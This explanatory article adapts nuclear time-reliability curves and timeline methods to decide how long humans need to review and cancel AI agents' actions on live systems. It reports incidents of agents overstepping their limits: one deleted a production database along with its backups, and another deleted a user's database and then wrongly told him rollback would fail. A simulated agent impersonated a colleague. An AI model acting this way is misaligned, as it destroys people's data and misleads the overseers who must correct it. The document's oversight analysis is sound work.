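# Time-reliability curves for human review of fast AI actions

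## Time-reliability curves and the problem of reviewing AI at machine speed

A time-reliability curve, sometimes called a time-reliability correlation, is a graph from nuclear safety analysis. It shows the probability that a plant's operators have not yet worked out what is wrong and what to do about it, as a function of the time they have had. Engineers developed these curves in the early 1980s to estimate how often a control-room crew would fail to respond to an accident before it damaged the reactor core. When a company lets an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by choosing and taking its own actions, change live systems under human review, a similar question is how likely the reviewer is to miss the chance to stop an action, given a certain number of minutes to look at it.

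Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain the production database that serves its customers. When the agent proposes a change, the software holds it for a fixed period so that a reviewer can read it and cancel it. If the reviewer has not decided by the end of that period, the change goes ahead. This rule is the timeout default, and the company could instead choose to block any change that nobody has approved. The company also has to choose the length of the hold. A hold that is too short lets harmful changes reach the database before anyone has understood them, while one that is too long leaves the agent idle for much of the day.

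### Putting people into a risk model

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to fail at tasks on which a system's safety depends. It developed as part of probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers list the ways a plant can be damaged and calculate how often to expect each one. They assign failure probabilities to the pumps and valves, and also to the human actions that safety depends on. The human error probability is the probability that a person or crew fails a defined task on one occasion. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) gives its usual range as 1 in 100,000 to 1 (certain failure), with ordinary skilled actions from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

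Analysts use the word "error" without assigning blame. They treat failure mostly as a product of circumstances and adjust its probability for conditions such as training or stress, which they call performance-shaping factors. Boring notes that some methods use up to fifty of these factors, while time-reliability methods can need only one, the time available. This is a drastic simplification, and much of the later argument about the curves concerns what it leaves out.

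Nuclear risk models began to include human error with the Reactor Safety Study of the 1970s, whose data and methods appear in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975) and a companion appendix. The study's analysts drew fault trees, diagrams that trace a system failure back to the events that could cause it. One event in several of these trees was a valve being closed when it should have been open. The valve might have failed mechanically, or an operator might have closed it for a test and forgotten to reopen it. In some systems, human and maintenance-related causes contributed far more to the probability of failure than the hardware did. The study needed answers only to within about a factor of ten, so giving a human error probability to two decimal places can overstate its precision.

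### Diagnosis and execution

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 drew attention to errors people make during an accident, as opposed to lapses in routine work beforehand, such as a forgotten valve. Forester, Cooper and colleagues (2009) recount in *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis* that a relief valve had stuck open and the crew did not recognise the state of the reactor, partly because they misunderstood the valve's indicator. They disbelieved other instruments whose readings did not fit. Their actions made sense given what they thought was happening, but made matters much worse. To model a failure like this, an analyst has to ask whether the crew will understand the event in time, separately from whether they can work the controls.

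Human reliability analysts therefore split a response into diagnosis and execution. Diagnosis means recognising that something is wrong, working out what it is and deciding what to do. Execution means carrying out the decision. For the database reviewer, diagnosis runs from noticing the held change to concluding that it would, say, delete live customer records. Execution is cancelling the change, which may take one click or may involve finding the right change among several and confirming that it has stopped.

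Weston, Whitehead and Graves (1987), in *Recovery Actions in PRA for the Risk Methods Integration and Evaluation Program*, combine the two with a short formula. Write P(ND) for the probability of no diagnosis within the time allowed for it, and P(NA) for the probability that the action then fails. The probability of no recovery, P(NR), is

P(NR) = P(ND) + P(NA) − P(ND) × P(NA)

The last term stops the sum from counting twice the occasions on which both would fail, and it has this form because the formula treats the two failures as independent. Suppose the reviewer has a 10% chance of not reaching a diagnosis before the hold expires and a 1% chance of botching the cancellation. Then P(NR) is 0.10 + 0.01 − 0.001, or 10.9%. The risk model multiplies this by the frequency of the event that needs recovering from. If the agent proposed twenty harmful changes a year, about two would get past the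 reviewer. (These inputs are invented, to show the arithmetic.)

The method slightly overestimates the chance of failure. In a worked example, Weston and colleagues give a crew 70 minutes to open a valve by hand, with 15 set aside for reaching and opening it and 55 left for diagnosis. A crew that took 56 minutes to diagnose and 13 to act would finish in 69 minutes, but the method would count this as a failure because diagnosis took longer than 55.

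### The curve

P(NA) can come from tables of error rates for physical tasks. P(ND) is harder to estimate, since a diagnosis may take thirty seconds or an hour. The time-reliability curve assumes that a trained crew, with alarms sounding and procedures available, will eventually reach the right diagnosis, so the probability of failure depends mainly on how long they have. Hall, Fragola and Wreathall put this idea into usable form in *Post Event Human Decision Errors* (1982). Their operator action tree, as Weston and colleagues describe it, has branches for three possible failures: the crew may not observe the event, may decide wrongly, or may not carry out the decision. A single time-reliability curve supplied the probability of failure for the thinking part, and the method assumed that execution always succeeded.

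To picture such a curve, put time along the horizontal axis, starting from the moment of the alarm or other cue, and put the probability of no correct diagnosis yet on the vertical axis. At time zero the curve stands at 1, because nobody has responded. It comes down as crews work the problem out and passes through 0.5 at the median response time, by which half of them have responded. After that it keeps falling towards zero, and the slowest crews form a long tail to the right. Analysts usually assume that response times are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow the familiar bell curve. Two numbers then fix the whole graph. The median, m, sets where it sits, and sigma, the standard deviation of the logarithm of response time, sets how fast it falls:

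P(no diagnosis by time t) = 1 − Φ[(log t − log m) / sigma]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution found in any statistics package.

Sigma deserves as much attention as the median. Weston and colleagues timed twelve operating crews from the LaSalle plant in Illinois in eight simulated severe accident scenarios, and fitted lognormal curves to ten groups of actions. The table below compares two of those groups. In one, the crew had to turn to low-pressure cooling systems because the high-pressure ones had failed. In the other, they had to override an automatic system that was making things worse. The failure percentages and the final row are calculated from the fitted medians and sigmas.

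| | Turn to low-pressure systems | Override an automatic system |
|---|---|---|
| Median response time | 8.9 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
| Sigma (base-10 logarithms) | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Observations | 10 | 24 |
| No diagnosis after 10 minutes | 34% | 21% |
| No diagnosis after 20 minutes | 0.2% | 8% |
| Time needed to reach 1% | 17 minutes | 62 minutes |

Crews were typically more than twice as fast at the override, but an analyst who allows 20 minutes should expect far more failures there because some crews took much longer than others. Sigmas from different sources are comparable only if they use the same logarithm base, since 0.52 in base ten is about 1.2 in natural logarithms. The fitted formula also gives estimates beyond the range of the data. For the low-pressure task, it puts the chance of no diagnosis after 40 minutes at about 3 in 100 million, but ten observations are too few to support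 that figure.

Most of the early curves were based on less evidence than this. The curve in the operator action tree came from expert opinion, as did most of the diagnosis curve in Alan Swain's 1983 handbook. The human cognitive reliability model of 1984 offered three curve shapes, which the analyst scales by the median time for the task. Weston and colleagues had hoped to sort events by expert ratings of difficulty, and first tried this on nine simulator drills. Operators and instructors rated each drill immediately after it ended. Individual ratings of the same drill often spanned nearly the whole scale, and ratings of how hard it was to choose a course of action were unrelated to how long crews took to choose one. The team dropped the ratings and grouped actions by operational similarity instead. Their result is a reason for caution about setting a hold period by asking reviewers how hard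 their job is.

Using a lognormal curve also means assuming that everyone eventually responds. Boring, Shirley and colleagues (2014) say explicitly in *Simulation and Non-Simulation Based Human Reliability Analysis Approaches* that the lognormal distributions in their simulations represent when an operator acts, not whether the operator acts at all. For the database, a curve can estimate how often a reviewer will still be reading when the hold expires, which is a non-response. But a reviewer who reads the whole change, misjudges it and approves it has made an error that more time may not prevent.

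### Agents act in seconds, reviewers in minutes

According to Forester and colleagues, operators at most nuclear plants have minutes to hours to recover. AI agents work faster than that. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague where to find some code. It renamed its own account to the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else, and waited for an answer until the run ended. The run contained 98 agent actions in 22 minutes, about one every 13 seconds. A person who spent two minutes reviewing each action would have needed more than three hours. But only two of the actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. A hold on consequential changes, like the one on the database, requires far less work from a reviewer than approving every step.

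The obvious alternative is to check the finished work, which is good enough for many tasks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a paper from August 2026, gives reasons why it is not always enough.

The paper points out that an agent's errors can be damaging or irreversible, that they occur in patterns that output checks do not reliably catch, and that no test before deployment can cover every sequence of actions open to a flexible agent. It concludes that people need to assess actions while the agent is running. In 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, which suggests that there is often something for a reviewer to find. These figures are rough because a language model did the annotation.

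The volume of AI work makes it difficult to review, as does its speed. The best record of how volume affects reviewers comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer. Compared with early 2025, the total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a human review with a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half. Automated reviewers filled the gap, and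 their coverage rose from about 19% to 84%.

None of this proves that worse code got through. The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, although He and colleagues regard that as a coarse measure of quality. The evidence also comes from only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

Open-source projects show a similar drift, though the evidence is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code review at 224 organisations that develop AI software in public. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author, and that share barely changed. The rate for pull requests with such traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the figures by contributor eliminated the gap. The clear decline was among a group of contributors that the paper calls "fleet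 operators", whose review rate fell from roughly 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In another open-source sample, *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by a person together with an AI closed with no explicit review.

Because a pull request can wait in a queue overnight, unlike a database change on a timer, these studies measure how thinly companies and projects spread human attention and provide little direct evidence about missed deadlines. They are still relevant to deadlines because a reviewer with twice the load reaches each held change later. Reviewing a change promptly also does not guarantee a good review. In user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people checking a verbose log of an agent's steps missed small errors that had large effects. A redesigned display reduced the time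 spent finding errors, which corresponds to a shorter median time on the curves.

### Borrowing the curves for AI review

A search found no published work that applies time-reliability curves to the oversight of AI. Their use for the database reviewer is adapted from nuclear methods, and any validation of those methods does not carry over. The nearest match is *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which sets conditions for effective human review of AI systems that build, defend and test software. One condition is that the decision window must exceed the time a competent reviewer needs. The paper says an action that cannot meet this condition does not belong in a queue for human approval. It proposes using the median review time relative to the window, along with the depth of the queue, as an indicator.

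The condition is sensible, but comparing the hold period with the median review time is a weak test of it. If the hold only just exceeds the median, nearly half of reviews will still be unfinished when the hold ends. How much longer the hold should be depends on sigma. If a company's review times varied as little as the LaSalle crews' times for turning to low-pressure cooling, it would need a hold of about 1.9 times the median to bring non-response down to 1%. If they varied as much as those crews' times for overriding an automatic system, it would need about 16 times the median.

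## Working out how much time a reviewer has

The hold on the database change is longer than the time the reviewer has to think about it. Some of the hold passes before anyone knows a change is waiting, and the reviewer needs some of it to cancel the change. An analyst who reads a time-reliability curve at the full length of the hold will therefore underestimate the chance of failure. The right figure is the time window, which is the time left for diagnosis after subtracting both.

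### Building the timeline

Nuclear analysts draw a timeline for each human action that they want to rely on in a risk model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, set out a standard version in its 2012 guidelines on reactor fires. The timeline starts with the event and ends when the action can no longer help, typically because the core or a component is irreversibly damaged. The guidelines call this period the system time window, T_sw. Engineers usually derive it by calculating how heat and water will behave in the plant.

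The delay, T_delay, runs from the start of the event until the operators acknowledge the cue. If the cue is a low-level alarm on a tank, the delay includes the time the tank takes to drain to that level. The execution time, T_exe, covers walking to the equipment, collecting tools, putting on protective clothing and working the controls. Analysts measure it in drills or by walking through the steps with plant staff. The time left for diagnosis is

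time window = T_sw − T_delay − T_exe

Before estimating a probability, the analyst checks whether the action is feasible. If diagnosis and execution together take longer than the time left after the cue, the guidelines set the human error probability to 1.

For AI review, it helps to separate the queue from the rest of the delay. The procedure then has four steps, shown here with illustrative figures for the database:

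1. Find when the action becomes irreversible, counting from the moment the agent submits it. The company holds each change for 12 minutes and then applies it, so the answer is 12 minutes.
2. Subtract the time before the reviewer knows that the change is waiting. The reviewer sees the notification after 1 minute.
3. Subtract the time the change spends behind other reviews. In the basic case the queue is empty.
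4. Subtract the time needed to cancel the change, including any lag before the software obeys. This takes 1 minute.

The window is 12 − 1 − 0 − 1, or 10 minutes. The table shows how it changes with a queue and without a hold.

| Case | Until irreversible | Notification | Queue | Cancelling | Time window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-minute hold, empty queue | 12 min | 1 min | 0 | 1 min | 10 min |
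| 12-minute hold, two 4-minute reviews ahead | 12 min | 1 min | 8 min | 1 min | 2 min |
| No hold, reviewer already watching | 2 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 s |

The last row is based on the generous assumptions that the change takes about 2 seconds to run and that the reviewer is watching and can stop it instantly. If notification and cancelling each take a minute, the result is negative and the reviewer cannot prevent the change.

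### When an action becomes irreversible

The point at which it is too late to act depends on physical processes in a reactor, but on how engineers have set up the software in a database. The deadline for a database can therefore differ between two ways of giving the same command.

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, tried to fix a credential problem in a test environment by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live database. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider, erased the database and its backups in nine seconds. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers who deleted a volume from the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The same deletion sent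 through the API, the interface that other programs use, took effect immediately. An analyst who relied on the dashboard's deadline would have wrongly concluded that a reviewer had two days to reverse the agent's deletion.

Railway recovered the data, and its *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that deletions through the API would also wait 48 hours. This is a real example of a hold that ends with the action going ahead. Railway emails the owner a restoration link when it queues the deletion, and removes the data permanently if the owner does nothing.

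Forty-eight hours is ample for diagnosis, so the main risk is that the owner misses or misunderstands the notice. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a support thread by meirelon, a customer saw that the volumes were still listed, wrongly concluded that the deletions had failed and kept repeating them. No harm followed, because the customer wanted the volumes gone. Someone who wanted to keep them could have made the same mistake and let the 48 hours run out.

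Other actions have no undo period. The company can't take back an email once the agent has sent it to a customer, so any review has to happen before it is sent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends fresh approval from the owner for external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and deployments, while letting low-risk reads proceed with logging.

### What happens if the reviewer does not answer

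If a reactor crew does nothing, the accident continues, so not responding is itself the failure. A company using an AI agent can choose what happens when a reviewer doesn't respond.

When changes proceed by default at timeout, the database case resembles the reactor case, because any harmful change that the reviewer has not cancelled within 12 minutes goes live.

When the default is to block, a harmful change does not go through if the reviewer runs out of time. Many coding agents already work roughly like this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent safeguards, describes "runtime approval", in which the agent pauses until a person decides. In the default mode of Claude Code, for example, a prompt appears for every action. A company can still use the curve to estimate how many changes will time out, but most of these will be harmless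 changes that it wanted, and the usual result is delay. Delay can also do harm when a change is urgent, such as a repair during an outage.

Reviewers are still under pressure to be quick when the agent is blocked, because they know it is waiting. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to agents, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If a reviewer approves everything to clear the queue, none of those approvals count as non-responses, even when they let harmful changes through.

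The third arrangement is to let the change take effect immediately, review it afterwards, and roll it back if necessary. The same timeline applies, except that it ends when rollback stops being possible, and restoration replaces cancellation. Suppose the company keeps a copy of the database for 24 hours, a reviewer sees the change after 6 hours, and restoring the copy takes 2. The reviewer then has 16 hours for diagnosis, compared with 10 minutes under the hold, but a bad change stays live for the full 24 hours if the reviewer uses all of that time. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the data is permanently lost. Restoring it shortly before the deadline can still mean a long outage. PocketOS got its data back, but Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

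The company should also test the rollback before relying on it, and should not take the agent's word on whether it works. When an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a user's database in 2025, it told him that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually anyway. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up while the data was still recoverable.

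A company can use different arrangements for different actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that approving every action becomes impossible once agents carry out long chains of them, and recommends matching oversight to each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. For the database, the company could use a rollback for a new index (a lookup table that speeds up searches) and a block for anything that deletes customer records.

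### Minimum times in nuclear design

Before time-reliability curves existed, nuclear designers had to decide whether a safety function could depend on an operator or had to be automatic. Many followed a "ten-minute rule", under which the design could not rely on any operator action in the first ten minutes of an accident. Bott and Haas, in *Safety Related Operator Action*, found no written statement of the rule or basis for it. In 1973 a group working for the American Nuclear Society turned it into a draft standard called N660. The Atomic Energy Commission voted against the draft the next year because it wanted more automation, and suggested margins as long as an hour.

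Under N660, the designer works backwards from the moment when the safety function must be complete. Suppose an operator has to start a pump to cool an overheating system. The designer subtracts the time the water needs to bring the temperature down, then the time the operator needs to start the pump. This gives the latest moment the operator can begin. The gap between the alarm and that moment must meet a minimum margin, which gives the operator time to recover from the initial shock, diagnose the event and plan a response. If the gap is too short, the designer has to automate the action or change the system.

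The margins were longer for rarer and more severe accidents because the group reasoned that operators would be under more stress and less familiar with what to do. The group admitted that the data then available could not justify the particular values. It went ahead because designers and regulators were settling the question case by case and needed something consistent.

N660 became the standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, which the American Nuclear Society first published in 1984 as *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions*. By the 1994 edition, its times had some support from simulator measurements. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) describes these times as 95th-percentile estimates of how long operators take. The table gives that paper's summary, where n is the number of separate manipulations, such as turning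 a switch.

| Expected frequency of the event | Diagnosis | Action | Total for one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 reactor-years | 5 min | 1 + n min | 7 min |
| Once in 10 to 100 reactor-years | 10 min | 3 + n min | 14 min |
| Less than once in 100 reactor-years | 20 min | 5 + n min | 26 min |

Practice varies around these figures. Lee and colleagues describe one type of pipe break for which the practice at Korean plants is to assume no operator action for 30 minutes, although the standard would allow it after 7. For the same break in the American design on which those plants were based, the US regulator accepted 10 minutes, although the break was classed there as a rarer event, for which the standard's minimum is 14. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, aims in its guidance *Early initiation of safety systems* for designs that need no operator action for about 30 minutes.

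Applying the table to the database shows how such a rule works. The reviewer has 11 minutes from seeing the notification, with 10 for diagnosis and 1 for cancelling. This satisfies the 7-minute minimum but neither of the longer ones. With two reviews ahead in the queue, only 3 minutes remain, which is too short for any class of event. The agent in the earlier example proposed twenty harmful changes a year, which would put them in the most frequent class. That class has a short minimum because operators know the event and how to respond, but a reviewer may see harmful changes often without having practised spotting them. The table's times come from control-room crews and should not serve as thresholds for AI review.

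A more basic limitation is that the standard, N660, treated reliability as a function of time alone. Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues called it inadequate for this reason in *Safety-Related Operator Actions*, a study for the US regulator. They argued that operators can fail even with enough time, although too little time may guarantee failure. Passing a time test is therefore not evidence that review works. The test is useful for ruling out human review where it has no realistic chance of working, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes the same use for AI.

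Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. It sets no minimum review time, but it may still constrain the timing of review indirectly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that a consent screen shown before an agent starts work does not satisfy the article, and that there must be a point at which someone can stop an action. The article's requirements take effect in December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

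### Common mistakes in the timeline

A common mistake is to count time before the cue. The database agent might work for 40 minutes before submitting its change, but none of that time helps a reviewer who does not yet know about the change. The notification delay should also include the time the reviewer takes to notice the message, which may be long at night.

Choosing the cue can be difficult even in a well-studied plant. Kim and Kim, in *Determining Cue Presentation Time for Diagnosis Error Probability of THERP-like Methods*, examined an emergency cooling operation for which the cue could be either the steam generators running dry or a pressure valve opening. In one scenario, the crew had 293 minutes. The steam generators ran dry at 205 minutes and the valve opened at 268. After subtracting a minute each for recognition and execution, the crew has 86 minutes for diagnosis if the first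 cue is used and 23 if the second is used. The estimated probability of a diagnosis failure is 36 times higher with the shorter window.

Kim and Kim propose using the earlier cue only if the crew would probably still be working through the steps it prompted when the later cue arrived. In this scenario, they estimate that the first cue would have stopped prompting the crew by about 245 minutes, so the analyst should use the 23-minute window. Similarly, if the database reviewer gets an early message about a task and a second one when the change is ready, the first message counts as the cue only if the reviewer is likely to keep following the task until the second arrives.

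Starting the clock too early can also make a task look harder than it is. *An algorithm for evaluating time-related human reliability* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a crew that had to finish an operation within 1,872 minutes of a reactor shutdown but could not begin until 1,782 minutes had passed. The work took 18 of the remaining 90 minutes, leaving 72 to spare. Counting from the shutdown leaves the same 72 minutes, but the crew appears to need 1,800 of 1,872 minutes. Because the paper's method uses the ratio of time available to time required, the earlier start raises the estimated chance of failure from about one in a million to 45%.

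A second mistake is to ignore the queue. The NRC's fire guidelines rule out a similar error in staffing, which is to count an operator who is fighting the fire as available to work a valve. With AI agents, a queue can form instantly. If the database agent submits four changes at once and each review takes 4 minutes, the first has a window of 10 minutes, the second 6 and the third 2. The fourth change's hold expires before the reviewer reaches it. This can happen even when the average number of changes per hour is low.

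*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking how long items wait for approval and setting a maximum load for each reviewer. Above that load, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The company could also start the 12-minute hold when the reviewer opens the change. The queue would then no longer reduce the time the reviewer has, but the agent would wait longer.

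Analysts can also go wrong by treating the window as known exactly. In an example from the NRC guidelines, the quickest operators can align a valve in 15 to 20 minutes, but all 65 crews tested finished within 35, so the analyst should use 35 minutes. The guidelines recommend collecting a range of times whenever the time required is close to the time available, because a few minutes can then determine whether the action is feasible. Kim and colleagues analyse one such action, in which a crew needs 3.6 minutes and has 4.05.

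For the database, suppose notification takes 1 to 3 minutes and cancelling takes 1 to 2. The window is then 7 to 10 minutes if the queue is empty, but with two reviews ahead, it is at most 2 minutes and could be less than zero.

If half of the changes arrive at an empty queue and have a 10-minute window, and half arrive behind two other reviews and have a 2-minute window, the analyst should read the curve at 10 minutes and at 2, then average the two probabilities. Averaging the windows instead gives 6 minutes, which is not the window for any of the changes.

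## Reading a failure probability from Swain's diagnosis curve

A reviewer with 10 minutes to diagnose a held database change has about a 10% chance of running out of time, if Alan Swain's curve for reactor crews fits the job. This is the easiest time-reliability curve to use, because an analyst who knows the time window can read the probability directly from it. It comes from Guttmann and Swain's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, which the US regulator published in August 1983. Most of the Handbook covers errors in following instructions, such as skipping a step or turning the wrong switch, and uses a method called THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction) to combine them. Diagnosis has a separate model, in which the probability of failure depends on time.

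### The nominal and screening tables

The Handbook gives two sets of failure probabilities for diagnosis. The screening values are deliberately high. An analyst first puts the screening value for a human action into the risk model, and if the overall result is still acceptable, that action needs no further study. The nominal values are best estimates, used for actions that matter enough to analyse in detail.

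| Time since the alarm | Nominal median | Error factor | Screening median | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.0 | – | 1.0 | – |
| 10 minutes | 0.1 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 20 minutes | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 30 minutes | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 60 minutes | 0.0001 | 30 | 0.001 | 10 |
| About a day (1,500 minutes) | 0.00001 | 30 | 0.0001 | 30 |

These are the values in common use. Anyone preparing a formal analysis should check them and their adjustment rules against the printed 1983 Handbook. Swain and Guttmann (1980), an earlier draft with the same title and report number, is not suitable for this check because its table of contents does not list the diagnosis model. The model is in Chapter 12 of the final version, but that chapter of the draft is about manual controls.

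For the database, the screening value at 10 minutes is 0.5. If the agent proposes twenty harmful changes a year, the company should provisionally expect ten to go live because the reviewer ran out of time. If the company could tolerate ten, it could stop the analysis there. Otherwise it would move to the nominal value, which gives two a year.

*A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983), the Handbook's companion volume, starts the clock at "some compelling indication of the event". A control-room alarm signals that something is wrong, but a reviewer who gets the same notification for every held change, harmless or not, learns only that there is something to read. Starting the clock at the notification is therefore generous to the reviewer.

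The curve also underestimates the failure probability for a reviewer who works alone. Bell and Swain note that, unlike the Handbook's other models, this one estimates the collective performance of everyone in the control room. In their worked example, three licensed operators are available to respond. One of them may notice what another has missed, and the failure probability of 0.1 at 10 minutes already includes that help. An analyst should therefore not multiply 0.1 by 0.1 when two people review each change.

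### Adjusting for a second event and for practice

Abnormal events in a plant often come in clusters. If a second event starts while the crew is still working on the first, the Handbook shifts the curve for the second event 10 minutes to the right. The probability of failure stays at 1 until 10 minutes, then falls to 0.1 at 20 minutes and 0.01 at 30. As a working rule, analysts apply the shift to events that begin within 10 minutes of each other.

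Suppose the database agent submits two harmful changes at once and the reviewer spends 4 minutes on the first. Treating those 4 minutes as queueing time leaves 6 of the original 10 minutes for the second, and the unshifted curve then gives a failure probability of roughly 17% to 28%, depending on how the analyst interpolates between the tabled values. The shifted curve, read at the full 10 minutes, gives a failure probability of 1. The analyst should use only one of these adjustments, because using both would count the same delay twice. Subtracting queueing time suits changes that the reviewer can finish dealing with one at a time. Shifting the curve is better when the first change is alarming enough to keep the reviewer busy after cancelling it, for instance with finding out what else the agent has done.

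Practice matters even more. The error factor gives each value an upper bound (the median multiplied by the factor) and a lower bound (the median divided by it), and the Handbook's rules tell the analyst when to use a bound in place of the median:

- Use the upper bound if training does not cover the event, if operators have practised it only in their initial training, or if interviews show that some of them do not know its symptoms.
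- Use the lower bound if the event is a well-known classic, such as the accident at Three Mile Island, and operators have both practised it in simulator refresher training and shown in interviews that they all recognise it.
- Use the median in all other cases.

If the company has never drilled its reviewers on harmful changes, the analyst must use the upper bound under these rules. At 10 minutes, the upper bound on the failure probability is 0.1 × 10, or 1, so the analyst can give the review no credit. The reviewers would need 20 minutes to lower the probability to 10% and 30 minutes to lower it to 1%. Reviewers with enough practice to meet the conditions for the lower bound would reach 1% in 10 minutes, 20 minutes sooner than reviewers with no practice.

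The size of that effect depends on error factors that nobody measured. Bell and Swain describe the bounds as covering roughly the 5th to the 95th percentile of the probabilities expected across all possible scenarios for an action. They say the bounds rest on subjective judgement and are not statistical confidence limits. The direction of the adjustment is plausible for AI review, but a company should not budget for drills assuming they will save exactly 20 minutes.

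### Converting medians to means

The Handbook's tables give median probabilities, but a risk model that counts expected failures needs the mean. The true probability is equally likely to be above or below the median. The mean is higher because it takes into account the possibility that the true probability is far higher than the best estimate, and the difference is large when the uncertainty is large.

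Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US regulator, illustrate the error factor with a median of 0.001 and a factor of 5. The 95th percentile is then 0.005 and the 5th percentile 0.0002. If the uncertainty is lognormal, the mean follows from the median and the error factor, EF:

mean = median × exp[(ln EF / 1.645)² / 2]

The 95th percentile of a normal distribution lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so ln EF / 1.645 is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the probability. It describes how unsure the analyst is about the probability, so it is different from the sigma of response times.

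An error factor of 5 gives a multiplier of about 1.6, a factor of 10 gives 2.7, and a factor of 30 gives 8.5. Applied to the nominal values, the formula produces these figures:

| Time since the alarm | Lower bound | Median | Mean | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 1.0 |
| 20 minutes | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.1 |
| 30 minutes | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0027 | 0.01 |
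| 60 minutes | 0.0000033 | 0.0001 | 0.00085 | 0.003 |
| About a day | 0.00000033 | 0.00001 | 0.000085 | 0.0003 |

The mean failure probability falls more slowly than the median where the error factor grows. Between 30 and 60 minutes, the median drops by a factor of ten but the mean by only about three, because the estimate is much more uncertain at an hour. An analyst who uses medians would overstate the benefit of extending a hold from half an hour to an hour.

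For the database, using the mean at 10 minutes instead of the median raises the estimate from two missed changes a year to about five. That is slightly too high, because a lognormal distribution with a median of 0.1 and an error factor of 10 puts 5% of its weight on probabilities greater than 1, which are impossible. Counting those as exactly 1 lowers the mean from 0.27 to 0.21, or about four missed changes a year. The problem is worse for the screening value at 10 minutes, which has an upper bound of 2.5. On the nominal curve, the correction is too small to matter from 20 minutes onward.

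### Very short and very long windows

The curve starts at a failure probability of 1 at 1 minute, which gives crews no credit for anything they work out in the first minute. This point is an anchor for the curve, not an observation that every crew fails.

Some crews are probably faster than that. The lognormal curve that Weston and colleagues fitted to the LaSalle crews' times for overriding an automatic system implies that about 13% of them would diagnose the event within a minute. Bell and Swain also mention plants with operating rules for certain events that remove the initial indecision if crews rehearse them properly. A company could write a similar rule for its reviewers, such as immediately cancelling any change that deletes a customer table. A failure probability of 1 at 1 minute would be too pessimistic for a reviewer who has practised the rule.

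Without such a rule, the anchor is a sensible default. It gives human review no credit when the database change runs immediately and the reviewer has 2 seconds to stop it. That conclusion requires no experiment, and the curve adds no evidence for it.

The anchor does more harm when it influences the readings between 1 and 10 minutes, where the tables have no values. A change that arrives behind two others has a 2-minute window. Joining the tabled points with a straight line gives a failure probability of 50% at 2 minutes if time and probability both have logarithmic scales, and 77% if only probability does. When half the changes have 10 minutes and half have 2, the average is 30% with the first graph and 44% with the second. An analyst should report both figures, because they differ only in the choice of time scale.

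The far end of the curve has a different weakness, which is that its probabilities are too low to confirm in simulator studies. To show with 95% confidence that crews fail less than once in 10,000 attempts, an experimenter would have to watch about 30,000 attempts without seeing a failure. Simulator studies involve dozens of crews at most. Kelly and Boring associate probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 with exceptionally good performance, and warn that regulation tempts people to push estimates unrealistically low. For Railway's 48-hour undo period, the curve would put the chance of no diagnosis below 1 in 100,000, but that figure doesn't include the chance that someone misses or misreads a notice.

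### Where the numbers came from

Swain's curve is an expert consensus guided by a small amount of simulator data. Bell and Swain write that there was relatively little information on errors of interpretation or decision-making, and that most of the Handbook's values are extrapolated from tasks outside nuclear plants that involve similar behaviour. They tell analysts to use better data if they can find it. Swain reportedly called the diagnosis curves speculative and a stop-gap.

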